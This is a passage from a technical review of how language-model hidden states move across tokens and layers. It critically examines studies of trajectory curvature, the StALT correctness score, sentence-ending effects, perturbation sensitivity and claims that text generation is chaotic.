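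The same paper keeps the text fixed and moves one hidden state by a fifth of the length of a step. Changes in curvature were reliably related to changes in entropy when the state moved along directions the sentence's path had been following, but not when it moved in random directions. This is better evidence than a correlation across texts, but the path's directions also connect the states of neighbouring tokens, so moving a state along them can make it more like the state of an earlier word. Entropy may change because of this difference in content rather than because of the curvature.

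The paper also reports on small GPT-2 models trained with a penalty on curvature in two middle layers. Their rows became straighter and their predictions slightly more confident, as measured by entropy, but their loss on new text stayed about the same. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that straightening causes good prediction.

### Longer contexts in Gemma 2

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether rows also become straighter as a model learns from its context. They used pretrained Gemma-2-27B and defined straightening as the average angle in the first layer minus the average angle in a later one. For 600 story passages, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25. It was weaker when they shuffled the tokens within each passage, so it depends partly on token order.

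They then placed 36 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "car", on a six-by-six grid that the model never saw. The input was a random walk on the grid, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. After a long walk, the model gave higher logits to neighbouring words than to others, so it had picked up the layout. Hidden-state trajectories for five-word test walks were straighter after a long context than after a short one, by 0.75 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Showing the model the exact test walk once beforehand made no further difference.

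In a harder version, each grid position stood for a group of four related words, and the walk showed one of them at random. The rows again became straighter, even for pairs of words that had never appeared next to each other in the context, so copying earlier pairs can't explain the straightening.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between straightening and the logits of neighbouring words, calculated from five averages, one for each context length from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Both quantities rise with context length, and almost any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate strongly over five points. A correlation across individual walks with the same context length would better test whether straighter rows go with better predictions.

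The pattern did not hold when the model had to answer questions after seeing examples. In one task, each example consisted of a country, some fixed formatting and the country's capital. The table gives the changes in the middle layers, with effect sizes in standard deviations where the paper reports them.

| Task and part of the text | Effect of more context | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, test walk | Straighter | 0.75 |
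| Grid with word groups, test walk | Straighter | 1.16 |
| Same, with unseen word pairs | Straighter | 0.6 |
| Capitals, question (after one example) | Less straight | 2.18 |
| Capitals, formatting | Straighter | |
| Capitals, answer | No clear change | |
| Riddles, list of choices | Straighter | 1.8 |
| Riddles, answer | Less straight | 1.0 |

The analysis of the capitals task included only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the model could give the right answer without a straighter path at the answer. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different tasks, and that only some of these mechanisms involve straightening. The results also fit a narrower explanation, in which rows straighten where the text continues a familiar pattern, such as a story, a walk on a grid or a repeated "A:". Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on the straightness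 of the rows, and they studied only one family of models.

### Curvature and human reading times

People read unexpected words more slowly. Researchers usually measure unexpectedness by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* tests whether the path of the hidden states predicts reading times beyond surprisal. At each word, it fits a line to the states of the three previous words in layer 6 of GPT-2, extends the line by one word and measures the distance to the word's actual state. This extrapolation error depends on both speed and direction.

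On ten stories read by 181 people, the error was almost uncorrelated with surprisal (r = 0.044), and it predicted slower reading even after accounting for surprisal. The effect was small. Compared with unsurprising words with a low error, unsurprising words with a high error took about 0.8% longer to read, and surprising words with a low error took about 4% longer. The error also helped to predict reading times for sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", although there were only 24 of these. On the stories, it improved the fit to reading times only slightly for GPT-2, but more clearly for two Pythia models.

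Readers may respond to a change of direction, but this is less certain. When measured in GPT-2, people read words with a large step faster and words with a large extrapolation error more slowly, which suggests that the error captures more than the size of the step. But in Pythia, the two measures' associations with reading time had the same sign.

The study also tests how well the fitted line's direction matches the next step. In layer 6, the average absolute cosine was 0.44, compared with 0.029 for two unrelated random vectors. But the fitted line and the next step share a point. A line fitted to x, y and z has the direction z − x, and the step to the next point, w, is w − z. If the points are independent, the angle between these two directions is again 120°, with a cosine of −1/2. Taking the absolute value removes the minus sign, so a path that doubles back counts as one that keeps its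 direction. Independent points would give 0.5 at this step and almost nothing at the one after, and the measured values were 0.44 and 0.10. With a window of five words, independent points would give 0.45, and the measured value was 0.39. Layer 6 therefore shows little sign of a direction that the next word could continue or break. The study also finds that direction fades after one word in this layer, and describes each word as effectively a fresh computation.

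The point extrapolated from three words is −2/3 x + 1/3 y + 4/3 z. If the points are independent, the three earlier words account for 70% of the expected squared error and the current word for 30%. Difficult words also tend to slow reading of the words after them. The study controls for the previous reading time and the current word's properties, but not for the properties of earlier words, so part of the effect could come from those words.

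In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) control for the length, frequency and surprisal of the previous two words, but they measure change across layers rather than across tokens. They use the tuned lens to find the depth around which a word's surprisal changes most. Across 81,957 words and ten models, people read equally surprising words more slowly when this depth was greater. Adding the depth improved predictions of reading time by an amount that varied between collections of text, and depths from untrained networks gave no improvement. Riccio and Maturo consider the untrained baseline necessary because untrained networks can reproduce much of the fit of some other predictors based on hidden states. The study of extrapolation error has no such baseline.

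### Separating the text from the model

In a given model, the text determines the token trajectory, so a difference in curvature between two texts may come largely from their words. If a text alternates between "yes" and "no", its embeddings alternate between two points, and the angle at layer 0 is 180° in any model that adds no position information there. Subtracting the first layer's angle, as both Hosseini papers do, removes much of this effect. Comparing the result with an untrained model's then shows how much of the remaining change comes from the architecture.

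Shuffling a prompt keeps its words but removes their order. A single shuffle may be unusual, so *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) averages over 20 shuffles of each 1,024-token prompt and compares them with the original at every layer. The paper measures the number of dimensions the states occupy, but the same design would work for curvature. However, shuffling removes grammar, topic development and common word pairs together, so it can't show which of them straightens the trajectory across tokens.

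Researchers can use matched texts to change one property at a time. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote arguments with the same logical structure about different topics and in different languages. The hidden states grouped by topic, but the steps between them and their curvature were more alike for arguments with the same logic. Shuffling the statements removed the similarity in steps and curvature but not in the states. Each step covers a whole statement, so the result doesn't directly apply to angles measured between tokens. Texts matched for measuring those angles should also have sentence breaks in the same places, because He and colleagues found that trajectories across tokens straighten briefly at the ends of sentences.

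Position needs its own control. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write each hidden state in a layer as a sum of four parts:

h = overall mean + position mean + text mean + remainder

The overall mean and the text mean are constant along a row, so they cancel in every step. The position mean remains, and it follows a smooth curve that is much the same for every text. In BLOOM, the curve had a similar shape even when the input was random tokens. The position mean's size relative to the states, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2 on web text. Some of a row's smoothness can therefore come from token position rather than from the text.

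In the grid experiment, the test walks with a short context were among the first 64 tokens, while those with a long context were near the end of sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, so context length and position changed together. Putting the same five words after a shuffled walk of equal length would keep their position but remove the grid structure from the context.

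## Measuring both trajectories in the same run

Each hidden state belongs to one layer and one token, so a single pass over a text provides both trajectories. Both are then measured on the same model, with the same words in the same positions. Furuya and Tanimura use this in their study of reasoning models to combine the two directions into a single score, while He, Homan and Hinzen compare the directions at the ends of sentences.

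### StALT: token change weighted by layer change

Furuya and Tanimura compared hidden states in correct and incorrect answers from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In Qwen3-0.6B, hidden states tended to change more in correct answers, both from token to token and from layer to layer. Correct and incorrect answers differed in token-to-token change across many of the upper layers, but they differed in layer-to-layer change in only a few. Furuya and Tanimura therefore used token-to-token change as the signal of correctness and layer-to-layer change to decide which layers to count.

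An earlier paper, *Tracing the Traces* (2025), had measured movement across the text in each layer and given every layer the same weight. Furuya and Tanimura's score, called StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition), gives layer l at token t the weight

weight[l,t] = exp(layer change[l,t] / τ) / sum over all layers k of exp(layer change[k,t] / τ)

It multiplies each token change by its weight, adds the products across layers, and averages these sums across tokens. The constant τ, normally 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the layers that change the vector most.

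Suppose the three-layer toy model has generated "the lazy dog", which gives two token steps, one to "lazy" and one to "dog". The layer changes at "dog" are the step lengths of the toy column, and the other changes are invented.

| Layer | "lazy": layer change | Weight | Token change | "dog": layer change | Weight | Token change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 2 | 2 | 0.52 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
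| 3 | 2.24 | 0.63 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.29 | 2 |

The weighted sums are 2.45 at "lazy" and 2.33 at "dog", so StALT is 2.39. Equal weights would give 2, and using only the layer with the largest layer change at each token would give 3.

If every hidden state were ten times as long, all the changes would be ten times as large, but StALT would rise to 30 rather than 23.9, because the exponentials would put almost all the weight on one layer. In real models, too, one layer seems to get almost all the weight. For the Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, StALT's accuracy is almost the same for every τ from nearly 0 to 10. Layer change therefore selects about one layer per token, and StALT is the token change in that layer.

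StALT may select the same layer nearly every time. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, found that hidden states in Qwen3 models grow sharply in about the last quarter of the layers, so the largest steps are probably there. If the recorded states include the model's final normalization, that normalization could be the largest step. Furuya and Tanimura compared StALT with an equal average over layers, but not with the token change in one fixed late layer. If a fixed layer did as well, the layer trajectory would add nothing at the level of individual tokens.

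### Predicting correct answers

Furuya and Tanimura tested five reasoning models and two other models on five sets of questions. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows their results averaged over the three Qwen3 models, which have 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For "Token count", shorter answers get higher scores, meaning they are treated as more likely to be correct.

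| Questions | Token count | Layer change only | Token change only | StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro, law, history and similar | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

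Replacing the layer weights with an equal average lowers the score by 0.01 to 0.06. Using only the change across layers lowers it by 0.11 to 0.25, so most of the information is in the change across tokens.

Counting tokens works nearly as well as StALT for the Qwen3 models, and better for the other two reasoning models, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b, on all five sets of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, gpt-oss-20b reached 0.77 with the token count and 0.60 with StALT. For the Qwen3 models, the model's confidence also did slightly better than StALT on the law and history questions, averaging 0.71 when measured by entropy.

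StALT still predicted correctness among answers of similar length, but Furuya and Tanimura show this only for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) show in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* that controlling for length can reverse a correlation. They followed token trajectories in six reasoning models and measured directness, the inverse of the length-to-chord ratio. On programming problems, directness had a median correlation of −0.73 with difficulty. But harder problems produce longer answers, which lowers directness even for random paths. After they removed the part of directness predicted by the logarithm of answer length, the correlation was +0.41. In comparable models without reasoning training, the corrected correlation was close to zero.

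StALT is an average per token, so a longer answer doesn't automatically change it the way it changes directness. The same regression would still show how much StALT adds beyond the token count in each model.

Furuya and Tanimura also tried to change the amount of reasoning. On mathematics problems, StALT was higher in the tuned Qwen3-4B than in its base model, and higher still with thinking mode switched on. Giving the model part of a worked solution lowered StALT. With the full solution, the average recovered, but only because more answers were correct, and correct answers have higher scores. StALT still fell among both correct and incorrect answers.

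On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, StALT was highest with thinking mode off, even though thinking mode made the answers more accurate. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that recalling facts dilutes the signal in long answers. This is possible, but a higher StALT is still not, by itself, a sign of more reasoning.

### The last word of a sentence

He et al. ran Qwen3-4B on English stories that people had also read word by word. They measured token curvature in the last layer and layer curvature from the first layer to the last. Token curvature rose shortly before the end of a sentence, reached its minimum at the last word and then recovered. Layer curvature and the length-to-chord ratio also fell at the last word. The cosine distance between consecutive tokens peaked at the first word of the next sentence, as did surprisal, whereas people slowed down most at the last word of a sentence.

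Layer curvature and token curvature both drop at the last word of a sentence, but token curvature there also depends on the first word of the next sentence. The causal mask prevents that next word from affecting layer curvature at the last word.

To test whether sentence endings matter beyond the effects of other variables, He and colleagues fitted two regressions for each measure. The first used the number of unresolved grammatical relations, the difficulty of resolving them, how poorly a word's meaning fits the four words before it, the word's position, and the story. The second added whether the word ended a sentence. They compared the regressions using AIC, which rewards a better fit and penalizes extra variables. Adding sentence endings improved the fit substantially for token curvature, layer curvature and the length-to-chord ratio, but only slightly for surprisal and token-to-token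 change.

He and colleagues conclude that sentence endings affect the model's internal geometry more than its next-token predictions. The regression can't fully support this contrast, because it marks only the last word of each sentence, while surprisal and token-to-token change peak at the first word of the next. At the last word, both were lower than the other variables predicted. A second marker for the first word would make the comparison fairer.

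The study covers one model and only written English narratives. He and colleagues also acknowledge that the effects at sentence endings may come from linguistic properties missing from their regressions.

### Why rows and columns can change together

The simplest reason is that the measures share vectors. If one hidden state moves far away from all the others, both its token change and its layer change increase. The steps around any four neighbouring cells are also tied together:

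(h[l,t] − h[l,t−1]) − (h[l−1,t] − h[l−1,t−1]) = (h[l,t] − h[l−1,t]) − (h[l,t−1] − h[l−1,t−1])

The left side of the equation is the difference between the token steps in two layers, and the right side is the difference between the layer steps at two tokens. Both sides contain the same four vectors with the same signs, so the equation holds for any grid, even one filled with random numbers. Some agreement between the directions therefore follows from arithmetic.

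Token identity can also affect both trajectories. Occurrences of the same word share an embedding and may follow similar columns. Row steps run between the states in these columns, so the word can affect them too. If certain words are common at the ends of sentences, their average rows and columns may differ from those of other words, even when they appear elsewhere in a sentence. Comparing the same word at the end and in the middle of sentences would control for this.

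Punctuation is a more specific problem in the sentence study. He et al. count a period as part of the word before it, so their average over the tokens of a sentence's last word usually includes a period. Including the period can by itself straighten both trajectories.

For the row, take three independent points whose squared distances from the centre of the cloud are a, b and c. The cosine of the turning angle at the middle point is

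cos θ = −b / √((a + b)(b + c))

With equal distances, the cosine is −1/2, which is an angle of 120°. If the middle point is the average of two independent states, b is half as large, so the cosine becomes −1/3 and the angle falls to 109°, although the model's dynamics have not changed. The states at "dog" and at the period after it are probably similar, which would make this drop smaller.

For the column, suppose "dog" takes the layer steps (1, 1) and (1, −1), while the period takes (1, −1) and (1, 1). Each path turns by 90°, but their average takes the step (1, 0) twice and doesn't turn.

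Because of the causal mask, the column at "dog" is identical in "She fed the lazy dog." and "She fed the lazy dog and left". Measuring that column without the period would therefore show whether the drop in layer curvature comes from words that tend to end sentences or from the punctuation. Words followed by commas would provide a second comparison, since they also include a punctuation token. Rerunning the model on the stories without periods would show how much of the effect remains when only grammar and meaning mark the ending.

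Even without averaging, punctuation tokens may behave unusually both across layers and across tokens. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that punctuation tokens carry a surprising amount of information about the context. It also found that tokens with more contextual information tended to have layer-to-layer changes that a single linear map could approximate well. But the role of periods differs between models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2 depended on the states at periods in its early layers, while swapping the state at the first period barely affected Gemma. Repeating the sentence study on another model would therefore test whether the results depend on how the model uses periods, as well as whether the numbers are stable.

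Vector length is a third shared cause, and it matters most for StALT. The distance between two vectors of length r at a fixed angle is proportional to r, so longer hidden states increase both token change and layer change. Zhang and colleagues found longer hidden states in Qwen3 models when thinking mode was on. The added length could explain at least part of the increase in StALT on the mathematics problems.

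A few tokens have extremely long vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that these are almost always the first token of a text or delimiters such as periods and newlines. In Qwen3 8B, their vectors jump in length at layer 7 and return to normal in the last two layers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the first token's vector jumps at the same layer in Qwen3-4B. Not every period has such a vector. For "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports extreme values mainly at "Summer" and the first period.

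A period of this kind produces a huge step in its column and another in its row. If one token in 100 had a change 300 times the usual size, it would make the average about four times as large. StALT leaves out the prompt, including the first token of the text, but not the punctuation in the answer. But these tokens can't explain the lower length-to-chord ratio at sentence endings, because a vector that grows enormously and then shrinks again has a long path and a short chord, which raises the ratio.

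One of Furuya and Tanimura's own tests suggests that length doesn't fully explain StALT either. They replaced distance with cosine similarity, which ignores length. On GSM8K, similarity between successive tokens gave an AUROC of 0.16 to 0.19 for the Qwen3 models. Because similarity is high when little changes, a value below 0.5 means that direction changes more in correct answers. Reversing the sign gives 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for distance. Direction alone is therefore about as informative as distance on this benchmark, although Furuya and Tanimura concluded from the test that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement.

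To control for vector length, one can rescale every hidden state to the same length before measuring across layers or across tokens, and report results with and without the extreme tokens. For the curvature measures, one should first centre the states, because the turning angle across tokens depends on each state's distance from the centre of the cloud.

Evidence for a shared dynamic would also have to link the two directions within individual sentences. He et al. compare average profiles, which can both dip at the last word even if sentences with straighter rows don't tend to have straighter columns. A better test would take many occurrences of the same word with the same punctuation, adjust for vector length and position, and check whether straighter rows still go with straighter columns. It would also compute the two measures from different cells where possible and use an untrained model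 as a baseline.

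## Testing how a small change spreads across layers and across tokens

Unlike the measurements so far, a perturbation test shows the path a model would have taken from a slightly different hidden state, as well as the path it took. Researchers run the model twice, make a small change to a hidden state in the second run, and track the difference between the runs. Lyapunov exponents come from the same kind of comparison, so claims that language models are chaotic depend largely on these tests.

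### Setting up the two runs

| | Across layers | Across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What to change | One hidden state h[l,t] or its embedding | The prompt's embeddings or its cached keys and values |
| How much | Several sizes, all above the rounding error and small enough that doubling the change doubles the effect | The same, but too small to alter the first generated token |
| What to hold fixed | The text, weights, number format and batch size | The prompt, weights, number format, batch size and greedy decoding; in a second version, also the generated text |
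| What to compare | The same position at each later layer | The same layer at each later position, and the first token that differs |

Batch size, the number of texts the hardware processes together, can affect the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Running the unchanged prompt at two batch sizes shows how large a difference rounding alone produces.

When both runs receive the same text, the change can reach later tokens only through the cache. In free generation, it can also alter which tokens the model produces, so comparing the two shows how much of the separation between the runs depends on a changed token.

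The norm of hidden states usually grows with depth, so a test across layers should also report the difference between the original and changed hidden states relative to their norm. Otherwise, a difference that grows only in proportion to the norm looks like growing sensitivity.

### From layer to layer

Jaca and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer reasoning model. They created a set of slightly different starting vectors around a single token and measured how much the vectors differed at each layer. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters, behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that the middle layers mix in as much context as possible and that the last layers then settle on a prediction, but the experiment doesn't test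 this explanation.

In the middle layers, the difference was proportional to the size of the initial change raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the initial change almost exactly doubled the later difference. This exponent compares changes of different sizes at the same layer. It is therefore not a Lyapunov exponent, which measures how one change grows or shrinks across successive layers. Any smooth function responds in proportion to a small enough change, so an exponent near 1 does not show whether repeating the function leads to chaos.

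For very small changes, the later difference was no longer proportional to the initial change and stayed at a constant minimum. The model used 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1. Rounding either removes a smaller change to such a number or enlarges it to the full gap between neighboring values.

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) examined this floor in Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, mostly with 32-bit numbers. They changed an input embedding by a distance ε and divided the resulting change in the final hidden state by ε. At ε = 0.1, the result depended on the direction of the change, as the Jacobian predicts. At ε = 10^−10, changes in all directions had similar and very large effects relative to their size. When they increased ε in tiny steps, the output usually stayed exactly the same but occasionally jumped. For Llama,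 the distance between successive outputs divided by the step in ε had a median of zero and a mean in the millions.

In the range that Islam and colleagues call chaotic, where rounding dominates, dividing a rounding jump of a given size by a tiny ε produces a huge ratio even if the model doesn't amplify differences from layer to layer. Their results with averaging support this explanation. In one direction, a single pair of runs gave a ratio above 900, but averaging 100 runs with slight added noise brought it down to about 600, close to the Jacobian's value of 615. An estimate of sensitivity should therefore stay the same when the initial change gets smaller.

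Jaca and colleagues also computed separate Jacobians for the parts of a layer to find out which ones amplify a change. Attention and the feed-forward block could both enlarge small changes. Normalization counteracts this by removing the part of the change that points along the hidden state and dividing the rest by the state's size. The residual connection bypasses normalization and carries the whole change onward.

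Their evidence for amplification is mainly that the spectral norm of both Jacobians was above 1 at every layer. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a small change can grow in one step. This is weak evidence of growth over many steps, because the direction that one step stretches most may not be one that the next step stretches.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) shows that the norm of a one-step Jacobian can be misleading. Jones ran a loop in which a Qwen model repeatedly receives an average of its possible next-token embeddings as input. The average logarithm of the one-step norm was positive in all runs, including those that settled into a cycle. Its median was 2.98 per step in chaotic runs and 2.57 in periodic ones, while the median Lyapunov exponent in the chaotic runs was only 0.30. To distinguish chaotic from periodic runs, Jones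 had to multiply the Jacobians of several steps before taking the norm.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied Jacobians across the layers of three models and calculated the effective rank of the product, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a change still has a substantial effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. An OLMo model's effective rank was 326 before training and about 42 after, so the narrowing is mostly a result of training. On average, a random change has only about 4% of its length in any given set of seven dimensions, so testing a few random directions could greatly underestimate a model's response to the changes it is most sensitive to.

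The same study found that early layers mostly rotate changes, while late layers come closer to stretching them along fixed axes. Early Jacobians are also strongly non-normal, which means that they can enlarge a change temporarily even if repeating them would eventually shrink it. For example, take the rule

(x, y) → (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y)

It turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), a vector about ten times as long. But y halves at every step, and x eventually shrinks too, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. A network that stopped after one or two of these steps would show only the growth.

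Jaca and colleagues see a parallel between this study and their own results, and both groups found that early and late layers behave differently. But Fernando and Guitchounts computed each Jacobian for a single token with no other tokens in its context, so their results can't confirm the role of attention. Softmax always gives that token an attention weight of 1, so the Jacobian leaves out any change in attention weights. In Jaca and colleagues' analysis, those changes are the main way attention amplifies a perturbation.

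### From token to token

For the token test, Jaca and colleagues added a random change with a total length of 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings. They generated an answer from each version with greedy decoding and compared the final-layer states, averaged over windows of 16 tokens.

In about 90% of pairs, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. When one token differed, the distance jumped, then soon levelled off because normalization keeps hidden states within a limited range. The other pairs followed different patterns.

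A greedy model picks a different token only if the change reverses the order of the top logits. Suppose that a model continues "the lazy dog", and that a perturbation shifts the gap between the top two logits by 0.02 in favour of the second token at every step:

| Step | Top two tokens | Original gap | Gap after the change | Original text | Changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sleeps, barks | 0.40 | 0.38 | sleeps | sleeps |
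| 2 | on, in | 0.25 | 0.23 | on | on |
| 3 | the, a | 0.01 | −0.01 | the | a |

The texts diverge at step 3. If only these two tokens are possible, the probability of "the" falls from 50.25% to 49.75%, so greedy decoding picks "a" instead. From step 4 onwards, one run continues "the lazy dog sleeps on the" and the other "the lazy dog sleeps on a", so the difference between their inputs is no longer small. If the perturbation had favoured "the", the gap at step 3 would have been 0.03 and the texts would have stayed the same.

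In this example, the effect of the perturbation stays at 0.02 at every step, and the fork occurs when the model reaches a near-tie. A long quiet period followed by a jump is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model amplified a hidden difference.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, studied such forks by running the same models in two 16-bit number formats. With TinyLlama 1.1B, the two formats produced different texts for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. Switching formats typically changed a logit by about 0.026 and the gap between two logits by about 0.037. The size of the hidden-state error was a poor guide to whether a fork would happen, since errors were about as large in the pairs that forked as in those that didn't. The logit gaps differed much more. Of the 59 forks, 30 happened at an exact tie, while the median gap in comparable problems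 without a fork was 5.9. For the other 29 forks, the gap was at least 0.001, and Du and colleagues attribute these forks to errors that had built up earlier.

Rounding differences can change a model's output even when the prompt and number format stay the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers. The number of other requests on the server varied, which changed the batch size, the order of additions and therefore the rounding. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

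Jaca and colleagues made their perturbations almost as small as 16-bit arithmetic allows, so rounding may have affected when their texts diverged. Unperturbed runs with different rounding would provide a baseline, and more precise arithmetic would also help. In one comparison in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), more than 90% of greedy answers diverged across hardware and software settings with a 16-bit format, but only 2.2% did with 32-bit numbers.

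### How the cache carries a change

To test how attention carries a change in the prompt to later tokens, Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to the most recent w tokens:

- At w = 1, each token attended only to itself, and the texts never forked.
- With very small windows above 1, they forked almost immediately.
- With intermediate windows, they again never forked during the test.
- With large windows that still included the prompt, they forked consistently but later.

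According to Jaca and colleagues, the larger context in intermediate windows weakens the perturbation's effect on the first generated tokens. By the time the prompt has left the window, both runs have the same generated tokens in it, so no difference remains to make them diverge.

The cached states of those generated tokens can still carry a trace of the perturbation, but only for a limited distance. If every layer uses a window of w tokens, the trace can move at most w − 1 positions per layer. In a 28-layer model with a window of 16, it can reach at most 28 × 15 = 420 positions beyond the prompt. If the texts are still identical beyond that point, the hidden states at new positions are identical too.

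The experiment shows that attention carries the perturbation to later tokens, but not that the perturbation grows on the way. In the intermediate windows, the difference disappears completely, whereas in a chaotic system small differences keep growing.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' concept-injection experiment tests the cache more directly because it keeps the text fixed. Adding a document explaining how earlier hidden states can affect later ones raised the post-injection probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms stayed below 1%.

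How much a change in the cache affects the output can therefore depend on the text that comes after it. Without the document, the output showed almost no lasting effect from the injection, but the logit lens showed a clear difference from about layer 48. The difference peaked around layers 58 to 62 and faded in the last two or three layers.

Random noise of the same length had almost no effect on the answer, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. The injection barely affected answers to simple factual questions but changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that often confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The document's effect also varied between models, and in Llama 3.3 70B it reduced detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

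The injected change therefore persisted through the cache. However, the researchers added a large vector at 22 layers, so this result doesn't show that a tiny change grows.

### Lyapunov exponents with a limited number of layers

A Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average, but a layer trajectory ends after L steps. One can still turn the growth across a model into an average rate per layer, but this is not a long-run rate, and it depends on where the measurement stops. Suppose a difference in a 28-layer model grows twentyfold in the first four layers, stays the same up to layer 20 and halves by layer 28. The average rate is 0.75 per layer after four layers, 0.15 after 20 and 0.08 after 28.

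Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that layers differ from one another and are finite in number. They therefore define a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" between layers m and n:

λ[m,n] = ln(difference at layer n / difference at layer m) / (n − m)

This is a reasonable summary of sensitivity between two layers. Li and colleagues conclude that language models are chaotic systems, but showing this would require much more than a positive value over part of a network.

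Their main experiment covers only one layer at a time. They gave a 40-layer Qwen model the text "Cats are animals" and changed one number in a hidden state by 0.01 or by 1%. They measured how much each number in the next layer's output changed, and counted it as divergent if it changed by more than the original perturbation. Most numbers converged in shallow layers, while many diverged in deep ones.

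Counting each number separately can hide growth in the overall difference. If a perturbation of 0.01 changed all 5,120 numbers in a hidden state by 0.005, each number would count as convergent, but the length of the difference vector would be 0.005 × √5,120 ≈ 0.36, or 36 times the original perturbation. Jaca and colleagues found growth in early layers and shrinkage in late ones, which looks like the reverse of this result, but the two studies measured different things and used different models.

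In another experiment, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of activations in each layer to zero, and accuracy on Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. This shows that the model depends on these activations, but it doesn't test sensitivity to initial conditions, because the intervention changes the update at every layer. Such a change could also make a non-chaotic system fail.

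### Is text generation chaotic?

A long-run growth rate makes more sense across tokens than across layers, because a model can take thousands of token steps with the same weights. Jaca and colleagues tried to fit exponential growth to the distance between two runs, but report that the fits were generally poor. The shape of the curve also depended on how they measured distance, with some measures showing a sudden jump and others a gradual separation for the same pair of runs. Comparing whole sentences with a separate embedding model gave smoother curves, because each vector summarized many tokens.

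They reply that jumps are normal in chaotic systems with discrete states. Two trajectories may stay close in regions where differences hardly grow, then separate quickly when they reach a region of strong expansion. In their view, discrete tokens prevent a reliable estimate of the exponent but don't rule out chaos. A poor exponential fit therefore isn't decisive against their claim, but the jumps aren't positive evidence of chaos either, since the example with the three logit gaps produces the same pattern without any expansion.

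There is also a more basic problem with a positive exponent in an ordinary transformer. While both runs have the same text, a perturbation can pass through at most L layers, however many tokens follow. Suppose that each layer enlarges the largest difference at any position by a factor of at most C. Normalization bounds the layer's inputs and the attention weights always add up to one, so a single C works for texts of any length. After n tokens, the largest difference is at most C^L times the initial one, and the average growth rate is at most

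ln(C^L) / n = L ln C / n

This approaches zero as n increases. C may be enormous, so differences can grow a lot at first, but they can't keep growing exponentially from token to token unless the text changes. Lyapunov exponents are defined for infinitely small perturbations, which don't change the text under greedy decoding unless the top logits are exactly tied. The observed separations therefore show sensitivity to small but finite changes, but not chaos in the strict sense, which requires a positive long-run exponent.

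Jones' feedback loop avoids this limit because the model's continuous output returns to the bottom layer at every step, which makes a standard Lyapunov test possible. Jones started two copies 10^−6 apart, let both take a step, and recorded how much the distance had grown. Jones then moved the second copy back to the original distance and repeated the process. Jones also tried different starting distances, since a real exponent shouldn't depend on them.

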